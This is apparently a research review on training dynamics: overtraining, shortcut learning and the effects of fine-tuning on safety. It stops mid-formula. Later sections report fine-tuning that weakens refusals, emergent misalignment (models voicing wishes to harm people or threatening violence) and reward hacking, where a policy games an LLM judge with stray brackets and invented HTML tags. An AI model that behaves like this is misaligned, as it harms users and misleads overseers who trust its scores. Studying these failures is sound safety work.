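Overfitting returns when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier work on scaling laws, which found that a few passes over the same text can be nearly as useful as an equal amount of new text, but that the benefit of further passes falls sharply. Eventually, more passes do harm. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained for 100 epochs on a very small collection reached its lowest validation loss, 4.015, at epoch 16. The loss then rose for the rest of training and ended well above its level after one epoch.

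The best stopping time depends on other training settings as well as the data, since some settings can delay overfitting. Strong weight decay delays it, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports a further improvement from adding a second loss, in which the model predicts the next token with some of the input hidden at random. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller batches than usual work better on repeated data, probably because their gradient noise acts as a regulariser. Cutting the documents into new sequences at each epoch also made it worthwhile to repeat the data more times.

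Fine-tuning can benefit from even more repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* finds that, for the same amount of computation, several epochs on fewer examples of long step-by-step reasoning can work better than one pass over more of them.

### Can pretraining last too long?

Even when a model never repeats text and its loss keeps falling, more pretraining can make it worse after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each one on the same instruction data, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% worse on AlpacaEval and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions, than the one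 pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

Under the same conditions, a 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but it might with more. The smaller model's decline began at around 2,500 tokens per weight, and the larger one was trained on only about 430. If the onset depends on that ratio, the larger model's decline would begin at around 17 trillion tokens.

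These checkpoints all came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later ones had trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. With enough noise, the loss of the noisy models first fell and then rose as pretraining grew longer.

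Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Tuning the rate separately for each model helped but did not always prevent the decline. For the 30-million-weight models, long pretraining eventually hurt performance on the new task in two of six cases and raised the loss on the original web text in four.

Springer and colleagues explain the trade-off with a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Suppose each layer is a d × d matrix, and that noise with standard deviation γ then disturbs every weight. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise another pattern to damage. The net change in the loss after the disturbance is at least

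(2dγ² − σ)σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 can lower the loss by up to 3, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by at least 0.04. The weak patterns are learned late in pretraining, so at some point further training does more harm than good. The harm here comes from later changes to the weights, since the data are perfect, whereas in least squares the weak directions were harmful because of noise in the labels.

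Rofin and colleagues instead attribute overtraining to the decay of the learning rate, which makes the model sharper. The experiments with small models do not distinguish between the two explanations, because a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates. Rofin and colleagues also studied why fast fine-tuning does more damage. As they lengthened a single fine-tuning step, the model's internal representations moved away from the pretrained ones roughly in proportion, but each further increase in length reduced the loss on the new task by less. Larger steps therefore change the pretrained model more for the same improvement.

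In other experiments too, long pretraining can make fine-tuning more fragile. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that more pretraining could make OLMo and a set of BERT models less stable when the researchers disturbed their later training, though it made small vision models more stable.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, changing gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction loss instead of switching at once. Longer pretraining then did less harm, and mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also helped. Developers who plan to fine-tune a model can therefore reduce the harm without stopping pretraining earlier.

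## Shortcuts: which rule is learned when several fit

The validation set used for early stopping usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same answers on that source. For example, the task in Waterbirds, a widely used collection of photographs, is to tell water birds from land birds, but most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A network can fit nearly all the photographs by recognising the background instead of the bird. The background is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in the situations that matter later.

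To detect shortcuts, researchers sort the test photographs into groups, one for each combination of bird and background. They measure accuracy in each group and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. Suppose a test set has 950 birds on their usual background, 25 water birds on land and 25 land birds on water. A network that uses only the background scores 95% on average, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

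### Why the wrong feature can win

Networks often learn simple features first, which is harmful when the simple feature is a shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a photograph into one image, so that either could reveal the label. The digit is easier to learn, and once a network uses it to classify the examples correctly, they produce little gradient for learning the photograph. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical account of early training in which a shortcut that varies little relative to its strength almost entirely determines the network's output on most examples.

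A preference for large margins can have the same effect. Suppose each of 100 photographs has three features: the bird's shape, with strength 1, the background, with strength 3, and a detail unique to that photograph, also with strength 3. The shape always matches the label, while the background matches it in 99 photographs and conflicts with it in one. The maximum-margin classifier uses the shortest weights that give every photograph a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Its scores break down as follows:

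| Photograph | Shape | Background | Unique detail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, background matches | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Training, background conflicts | 0.35 | −0.63 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| New, background conflicts | 0.35 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.28 |

The classifier fits all 100 photographs, but it memorises the exception and misclassifies a new bird on the wrong background. Using shape alone would also fit every photograph, but it would need a longer weight vector. With five conflicting photographs instead of one, memorising them requires a longer weight vector, and the score on a new conflicting photograph rises to 0.41, so the classifier labels it correctly. *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* shows that the preference for a large margin can favour a shortcut even without overparameterisation, and even when the reliable feature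 fully determines the label.

### A model in which the shortcut provably comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network of rectified linear units. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as XOR. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction q of the examples.

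A network has to combine the first two numbers to predict the label, while the third number, the shortcut, predicts it directly. At the start of training, both the XOR feature and the shortcut grow multiplicatively, but the shortcut also gets a direct push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d, ignoring logarithms, or about 100 when d = 10,000. As the shortcut grows, the network classifies most examples by a wide margin, and the gradient for learning the XOR rule shrinks exponentially.

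LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on examples where it fails. This happens even when there are enough training examples for the network to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires q to shrink faster than 1/log d, so conflicting examples must become vanishingly rare as d increases.

If q stays fixed, the conflicting examples eventually stop the shortcut from growing, at a margin of log((1 − q)/q). They then keep supplying gradient for the XOR rule. In an idealised model with one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate when the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut. For a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial XOR feature of size 0.001, their formula gives:

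| Conflicting examples | Margin from the shortcut | Steps until XOR overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 370 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 11,400 |

The stopping time can determine which rule the network uses. In simulations with d = 100 and enough conflicting examples, several hidden units learned the XOR rule around step 500. Other units kept the shortcut, so the network had learned both features.

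### Smaller batches and higher learning rates

Other researchers find that networks trained with noisier SGD rely less on shortcuts. In *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) report that higher learning rates and smaller batches improved robustness on several benchmarks, while full-batch gradient descent did not help and could make shortcut learning worse. They attribute the benefit to the penalty on minibatch gradients that Smith and colleagues derived. The noise-dependent part of this penalty grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B.

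A small linear example shows how this could work. The score for the correct label is a + b when the shortcut agrees with the label and a − b when it conflicts, where a is the reliable feature's contribution, held fixed, and b is the shortcut's. The loss is e^(−score). If 5% of examples conflict, the average loss is lowest at b = 1.47. There, each conflicting example has a gradient 19 times as large as an agreeing one, but there are 19 times as many agreeing examples, so the two groups' total gradients with respect to b cancel.

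The full-batch penalty is also lowest at b = 1.47, so it does not reduce use of the shortcut. With minibatches of one example, the penalty depends on squared gradients, and each conflicting example counts 361 times as much as an agreeing one. This penalty is lowest at b = 0.74, so it pushes the network to use the shortcut half as much. Mirzaie and colleagues prove that SGD reduces reliance on shortcuts in linear models.

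Hanada's simpler intuition is that if the only snow in a dataset appears behind huskies, most small batches contain no such picture and do not reinforce the link between snow and dogs. But in a linear model, a batch without snow leaves the weight on snow unchanged, and so would not remove the link. Noise could weaken the link through the penalty.

*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, a second-hand summary by Paper Notes of the work by Mirzaie and colleagues, shows the size of the gains by listing the best worst-group accuracy among six learning rates at each batch size. These are some of the results when 5% of training examples conflict with the shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender.

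| Batch size | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | Domino (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.7 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| 16 | 77.7 | 51.9 | 56.3 |
| 64 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 51.9 |
| 256 | 68.2 | 45.0 | 43.4 |

Small batches did best on all three datasets, but the CelebA figures do not fall steadily as batches grow. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.7% with batches of 8 to 53.7% with batches of 128, while average accuracy stayed near 92%, so the effect can be almost invisible in the usual test score. *The Silent Helper* likewise reports that stronger implicit regularisation improves worst-group accuracy by more than better overall generalisation can explain. Smaller batches also mean more updates per epoch, so some of the gain may come from more training.

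Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, propose a different mechanism. They trained most of their networks at a constant learning rate until the networks fitted every training example. The datasets included coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut and 2.5% of examples conflicted with it. They also included a ten-class extension of the domino data, where 10% of examples conflicted with the shortcut. Raising the learning rate improved accuracy on test data without the misleading correlation, until training became unstable. The main charts rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

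According to Barsbey and colleagues, networks learn the shortcut early at any learning rate. A high rate then makes the weights and scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confident about its mistakes. Suppose it relies entirely on the shortcut and gives each example a score of +u if the shortcut agrees with the label and −u if it conflicts. With the logistic loss and 10% conflicting examples, their share of the gradient on the scores is:

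| Size of score u | Share from conflicting examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 6 | 98% |

The rare examples dominate the updates, as if the training set contained many more of them. Large updates then disrupt the parts of the network that depend on the shortcut. With a low learning rate, the network can keep these parts and memorise the exceptions. As evidence, Barsbey and colleagues report that test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training. This fits the explanation, although the learning rate could also affect each quantity separately.

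In a comparison with batch size, momentum, weight penalties and two other methods on a ResNet-18, high learning rates matched or beat the alternatives on a combination of robustness, reliance on the right feature and compressibility. Adding a weight penalty sometimes improved the results further. High learning rates also helped a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned with AdamW.

### Do the findings conflict?

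SGD learns a shortcut in the XOR proof but weakens one in the experiments. However, the proof requires a small learning rate and extremely large batches, which make the minibatch penalty very weak, so Mirzaie and colleagues would also expect little protection against the shortcut. The proof does not establish how SGD would behave in the XOR model with small batches and a large learning rate.

It also assumes fresh examples at every step. Vyas and colleagues found that small batches gave no lasting advantage in one-pass training, so the benefit of noise could depend on repeating examples. However, they measured performance on familiar data, not reliance on shortcuts.

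The two explanations for the benefit of high learning rates are harder to reconcile. Confident mistakes can dominate a full-batch gradient too, so the mechanism proposed by Barsbey and colleagues does not obviously need minibatches. Mirzaie and colleagues found no benefit from full-batch training, which supports the noise-penalty explanation, but full-batch training can also perform poorly because it takes too few steps. Comparing the worst-group accuracy of full-batch and minibatch training at high learning rates, with equal numbers of steps, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

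Networks learn some shortcuts late in training. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) introduces two versions of an image dataset, one with a shortcut that networks learn early and one with a shortcut that they learn late. Methods that try to identify the groups automatically performed poorly on the version with the late shortcut. In the patch experiment by Li, Wei and Ma, a high learning rate helped by delaying the shortcut, whereas in the account by Barsbey and colleagues, a high learning rate helps the network stop using a shortcut it has already learned.

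Results for SGD may not carry over to Adam. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared the two on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adam gave significantly better worst-group accuracy than SGD and slightly better average accuracy. The paper attributes this to Adam learning a richer set of features, while SGD favours simpler ones.

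### Why group-robust training needed regularisation

Developers who know the groups in advance can use group-robust training to try to reduce the average loss in the group where it is highest. But an overparameterised network can bring the loss close to zero in every group by memorising the exceptions, which leaves almost no loss for the objective to reduce.

For example, suppose we multiply the loss on the one conflicting photograph among the 100 by 99, so that it counts as much as all the others together. On the first step from zero, the pushes on the background weight cancel, and the classifier learns to use shape. Once the scores are large, multiplying the logistic loss by 99 has the same effect as lowering that photograph's score by log 99, or about 4.6. The scores keep growing, so this fixed difference eventually stops mattering, and the classifier approaches the same maximum-margin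 solution as before, which relies on the background.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues combined group-robust training with either a much stronger L2 penalty than usual or early stopping. The stronger penalty and early stopping both limit how closely the network fits training examples that don't fit the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

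Later experiments also show that longer training can be harmful. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on four benchmarks after balancing the classes, by showing rare classes more often or giving them more weight in the loss. They found that worst-group accuracy could fall as training continued. In the XOR simulations, by contrast, stopping early would have kept the network from learning the right rule. The best time to stop therefore depends on whether, with further training, the network memorises exceptions or learns the rule that explains them.

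Stronger weight decay can also backfire. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?* finds that regularisation sometimes suppresses both the shortcut and the features that determine the label.

### Three rules for brackets

In Waterbirds, some training examples contradict the shortcut. If none do, even a perfect fit leaves the rule undetermined. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation with strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data:

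- **Equal count:** accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nested:** accept it only if, in addition, no closing bracket comes before its partner.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()((". They give different answers for "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as an out-of-distribution test.

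They trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay λ of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each combination, they used five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. The learning rate was always 0.0001. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay learned equal count. Without decay, 18 of the 30 one-layer models followed a third rule on the unfamiliar strings, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. On familiar data, this rule would accept about half of the strings that the model should reject. Li and colleagues suggest that it came from a circuit that was useful early in training. The models later learned to suppress this circuit on familiar strings, but without weight decay to remove it, it still determined their answers on unfamiliar ones.

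Weight decay made the outcome more consistent, but the rule it favoured depended on the model's depth. It pushed one- and three-layer models towards equal count and two-layer models towards nesting. All 30 two-layer models with λ = 0.01 learned the nested rule. The models that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings, so stopping when they first mastered those strings could have left them with a different rule.

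### Predicting the rule from the settings

Li and colleagues tested whether depth, number of heads and weight decay were enough to predict which models would follow the nested rule. They took random pairs of models, one that followed the nested rule and one that did not, and measured how often a predictor ranked the first higher. Guessing would give 0.5. The predictor scored 0.95 when its training data included other models with the same settings, but only 0.54 on combinations of depth and weight decay that were missing from that data.

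A developer who had already trained and tested many similar models could therefore often predict from the settings which rule the next one would learn. The settings alone were not reliable when the developer changed the depth or weight decay. For these new combinations, attention patterns on familiar strings gave better predictions, with a score of about 0.75.

Even with identical settings, networks sometimes learned different rules. In many cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data shifted accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

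The same thing happened with 79 language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. They had the same architecture and training procedure, without weight decay, and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All of them handled familiar sentences perfectly. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", some tended to move the main verb's "does" to the front, as English requires, while others tended to move "doesn't", the first auxiliary in the sentence.

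## Fine-tuned language models: unwanted behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but customers often fine-tune those models on their own data, which rarely include harmful requests. Like the training strings in the bracket experiment, these data don't determine how the model should respond to inputs they omit. The model can therefore become less likely to refuse harmful requests even while it fits the new data perfectly.

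### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested models before and after fine-tuning, using 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5. One epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised this rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

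For Llama-2, these runs used the recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128. In further runs, a higher rate (0.00005) and smaller batches (16 to 64) generally made the model more harmful. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger, less stable updates move the model further from its safety training. But smaller batches also mean more updates per epoch. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so an epoch takes about 400 updates with batches of 128 and 3,250 with batches of 16. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of gradient noise from the effect of more updates. Training for more epochs did not necessarily increase the harmfulness rate, perhaps because overfitting also made the model worse at carrying out harmful requests.

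Later work does not agree on all of these effects. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites another study in which harmfulness generally rose with the number of epochs, and notes that most researchers run each experiment only once, with one group of settings. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) confirms that harmfulness rises with the learning rate, reaching a plateau above 0.00005. On 100 selected examples, however, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes of 10 to 20, not at the smallest sizes.

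In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of safety often comes from poor optimisation choices, not an unavoidable trade-off. They reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%, without making the model less useful, by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps. They counted unsafe responses by matching keywords, which can count an unusually worded refusal as compliance. They also propose keeping a running average of the weights, which retains part of the original model.

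Other researchers see a real conflict between safety and the new task. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how much of both a fine-tuned model can have, which depend partly on how similar the safety data are to the original alignment data. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the gradients for the two aims tend to oppose each other. If g is the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of a loss that measures unsafe answers, a step of −ηg changes the second loss by about

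−η (s · g)

which is positive when the gradients point in opposing directions. Suppose both have length 1 and their dot product is −0.2. A step with η = 0.1 then lowers the task loss by 0.1 and raises the safety loss by 0.02. Ten steps with η = 0.01 do the same, as long as the gradients keep their directions.

A lower learning rate therefore cannot remove this conflict, but for the same training time it reduces the random movement from gradient noise, which does not help with the task. Both views can be right if good settings prevent the unnecessary damage and the conflict between gradients causes the remaining damage.

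*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also links the damage to total movement. It tracked the weights during harmless fine-tuning and found that safety declined as they drifted further in dangerous directions. *AsFT* (2025) describes safe weights as lying in a narrow basin. Moving along the line between an unaligned model and its aligned version preserves safety, while moving at right angles to this line quickly destroys it. Penalising movement at right angles kept the rate of harmful answers low over a wider range of learning rates than two defences that rely on additional data. The damage may be reversible, since *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour into less influential parts of weight space without erasing it.

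### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is broader, because the model produces harmful statements that nobody asked for. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

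In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. They trained each open model for one epoch on 5,400 examples with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

The researchers asked each open model to complete 240 sentences, three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, the largest model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated every completion from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a run as misaligned if the model trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than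 the one trained on secure code.

The results for GPT-4o show how this differs from weaker refusals. The version trained on insecure code refused 98.1% of harmful requests, close to the control's 99.0%. But it correctly answered only 63.5% of the questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with the control's 83.0%.

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned with both random seeds. Three more were misaligned with only one. Larger models tended to show a larger effect (correlation 0.67), but the correlation depends heavily on a few very large models.

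Schreiber and Goldstein also question how Betley and colleagues measured the effect. Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions because the answers were interesting, and found misaligned answers 20% of the time. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The judges also add uncertainty. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini rated the same 100 completions, their scores differed by 2.27 points on average, about twice the size of Qwen3-235B's effect. Averaging over 720 completions removes much of the random disagreement, but not a systematic bias in one judge.

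### Stopping before it appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved each open model at regular intervals and looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the control. They also measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then. The table shows all seven affected runs, each about 40 steps long.

| Run | Task learned (%) | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment |
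|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (seed 200) | 100.0 | step 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base (seed 200) | 100.0 | step 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (seed 200) | 98.5 | step 36 |
| Qwen3-235B (seed 100) | 96.6 | step 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (seed 100) | 93.3 | step 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (seed 200) | 87.2 | step 28 |
| Qwen3-235B (seed 200) | 75.1 | step 12 |

In five of the seven runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task at this checkpoint. Developers would have to test each checkpoint for misalignment to find this one, because validating on insecure code cannot reveal threats of violence.

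A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. At the end of training, one DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run scored 1.34 points below its control, a gap that was not significant, while a 1.02-point gap in a Qwen3-235B run was. Some of the checkpoints in the table could therefore have a gap of about a point that the test did not detect. The researchers also searched backwards from the end of training for the first checkpoint that passed, which favours late checkpoints that pass by chance.

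Schreiber and Goldstein then tried to bring the misalignment back with system prompts, instructions given to a model before a conversation. When prompted to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the control's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%. With several hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B reached 43–48%, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the control. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mainly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

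Stopping early also failed when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and every checkpoint after 90% of the learning showed significant misalignment. On average, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after 38.6% of the fall in training loss, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no such checkpoint. The researchers attribute this result to overlap between the training data and the test, since reckless medical advice directly teaches indifference to human safety. The comparison with code is not exact, because they measured progress by training loss for the medical data and by coding skill for the code.

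Some side effects appeared later. Seven of the 12 medical models also became less truthful on TruthfulQA. Six of these had a checkpoint without a significant decline, and in four of them that checkpoint came after at least 90% of the fall in loss. With insecure code, early stopping prevented the loss of truthfulness in 11 of 13 affected runs. In the other two, truthfulness began to fall when the models had learned less than 6% of the task. If a model learns the general behaviour before the specific skill, no stopping time can produce the skill without the behaviour.

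### Does a low learning rate do more than train less?

OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap between the insecure and secure versions fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

With the same number of steps, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value also cuts the effective training time to 3%, so this result does not show that small steps lead to a different solution. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the rate to slow training enough to avoid the late stage in which misalignment appears. They also suggest that a low rate might help a model find a narrower solution, but the experiment does not test this.

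A better test compares runs with the same training loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models with 32 billion weights each, and a few copies of Phi-4, on insecure code and on bad advice about money, medicine, cars and chemistry. In most cases, misalignment grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the fall in training loss. Fine-tuning on highly rated chemistry answers also caused some misalignment, though less than the worst-rated answers did.

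They then tried to break the link between loss and misalignment by changing the learning-rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with cosine schedules, some with restarts, and with schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They also varied the length of the warm-up and used peak rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003. If one schedule led to a narrower solution, its model should have behaved better than others with the same or higher loss.

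To look for such a case, Zhang and colleagues compared every pair of runs in which the run with the lower loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score. On a scale of 0 to 100, this was 16 points with only 24 questions, but 1.5 points with 320 questions about harmful topics and 4.1 with 200 ordinary user questions. The apparent advantage of some schedules was therefore mostly noise from testing too few questions.

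This is evidence that the schedule and learning rate acted mainly through the amount of training, but it comes from one model and one dataset, with learning rates that differed only threefold. Training loss was also more strongly correlated with alignment on the harmful topics (0.84) than on the ordinary questions (0.51), where it explains only about a quarter of the variation between runs.

Zhang and colleagues' findings are compatible with successful early stopping, because training loss can keep falling after a model has mastered a task. If the probability of the insecure line of code rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the model's preferred answer stays the same, but the loss on that line falls from 0.105 to 0.010. If misalignment follows the logarithm of the loss, it would keep growing during this stage. Stopping during this stage leaves the training loss higher than it could be but loses little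 of the skill that the developer wanted.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model can fit training data containing bad medical advice without giving bad advice about anything else. Zhang and colleagues cite *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) for the result that the general solution, in which the model also gives bad advice on other subjects, is easier to reach because it is more efficient and more stable. This means that it reaches a given loss with a smaller change to the weights and loses less of its fit when noise disturbs them.

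A model with three weights shows how the two measures work. Let its tendency to give bad advice be 3w + uv on medical questions and 3w on all others. Here w controls a general tendency that pretraining has made easy to shift, while u and v must work together to recognise a medical question and respond badly. The training data contain only medical questions and require a score of 3. Two of the solutions are:

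| | General | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (w, u, v) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1.73, 1.73) |
| Bad advice on medical questions | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice on other questions | 3 | 0 |
| Squared norm of the weights | 1 | 6 |
| Rise in squared loss from noise of size 0.1 in each weight | 0.045 | 0.075 |

The general solution is more efficient and more stable. Gradient descent with very small steps, starting from w = 0 and u = v = 0.1, ends with 3w = 2.98, so almost all the bad advice spreads to other questions. The outcome depends on how strongly w affects the answers. If the coefficient of w were 1 instead of 3, the general solution would have a squared norm of 9 and the narrow one would be more efficient.

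Zhang and colleagues found signs of such a shared tendency in their models. Fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activations in similar directions on training questions and on unrelated test questions. The shifts were more similar when the model already represented the two kinds of question in overlapping ways. The researchers suggest that without varied examples, a model cannot learn where to stop applying the new behaviour.

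A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty can supply the missing information. It measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities p have moved from the original model's probabilities q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to an ordinary question 1% of the time. The penalty is 0.004 if fine-tuning raises this rate to 2%, and 1.61 if it raises the rate to 50%. Applying the penalty to questions outside medicine discourages a general change in behaviour while leaving the model free to learn the medical task.

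In the example with three weights, a penalty proportional to (3w)² acts as the KL penalty. Many combinations of weights fit the medical data, but only those with w = 0 and uv = 3 also make the penalty zero. But if training continues with weight decay and without the KL penalty, the weights drift from this narrow solution back to the general one, which has a smaller norm.

A penalty on the training examples themselves works differently, because it also holds back the new task. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) therefore adjusts its strength during training, using the loss

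αL_task + (1 − α)L_KL

where α falls when the predicted risk of harm rises. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the average harm score was 0.629 without a defence, 0.089 with an existing constrained method and 0.065 with the adaptive penalty. The adaptive penalty had the best score in 23 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, but most of the improvement was already available from the simpler defence.

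### Reinforcement learning on an imperfect reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The rating is usually a stand-in for what the developers want. It can come from a reward model trained on human preferences, a fixed rule, or another language model acting as a judge. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to score well without doing what the developers intended.

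In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems, with a slightly larger Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have kept the better model, but no one could have identified that point from the reward alone.

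The usual safeguard is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If R is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible model under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

q · exp(R/β)

where q is the answer's original probability. Suppose a trick has an original probability of 0.1% and a reward of 5, while all honest answers have a reward of 1. Without a penalty, the best strategy is always to use the trick. With β = 2 the model would use it 0.7% of the time, with β = 1 about 5%, and with β = 0.5 about 75%. But the same calculation applies to a rare answer that is truly better, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the trick would also suppress that answer.

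Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising steep gradients instead of distance from the original model. If J is the average reward, training maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²

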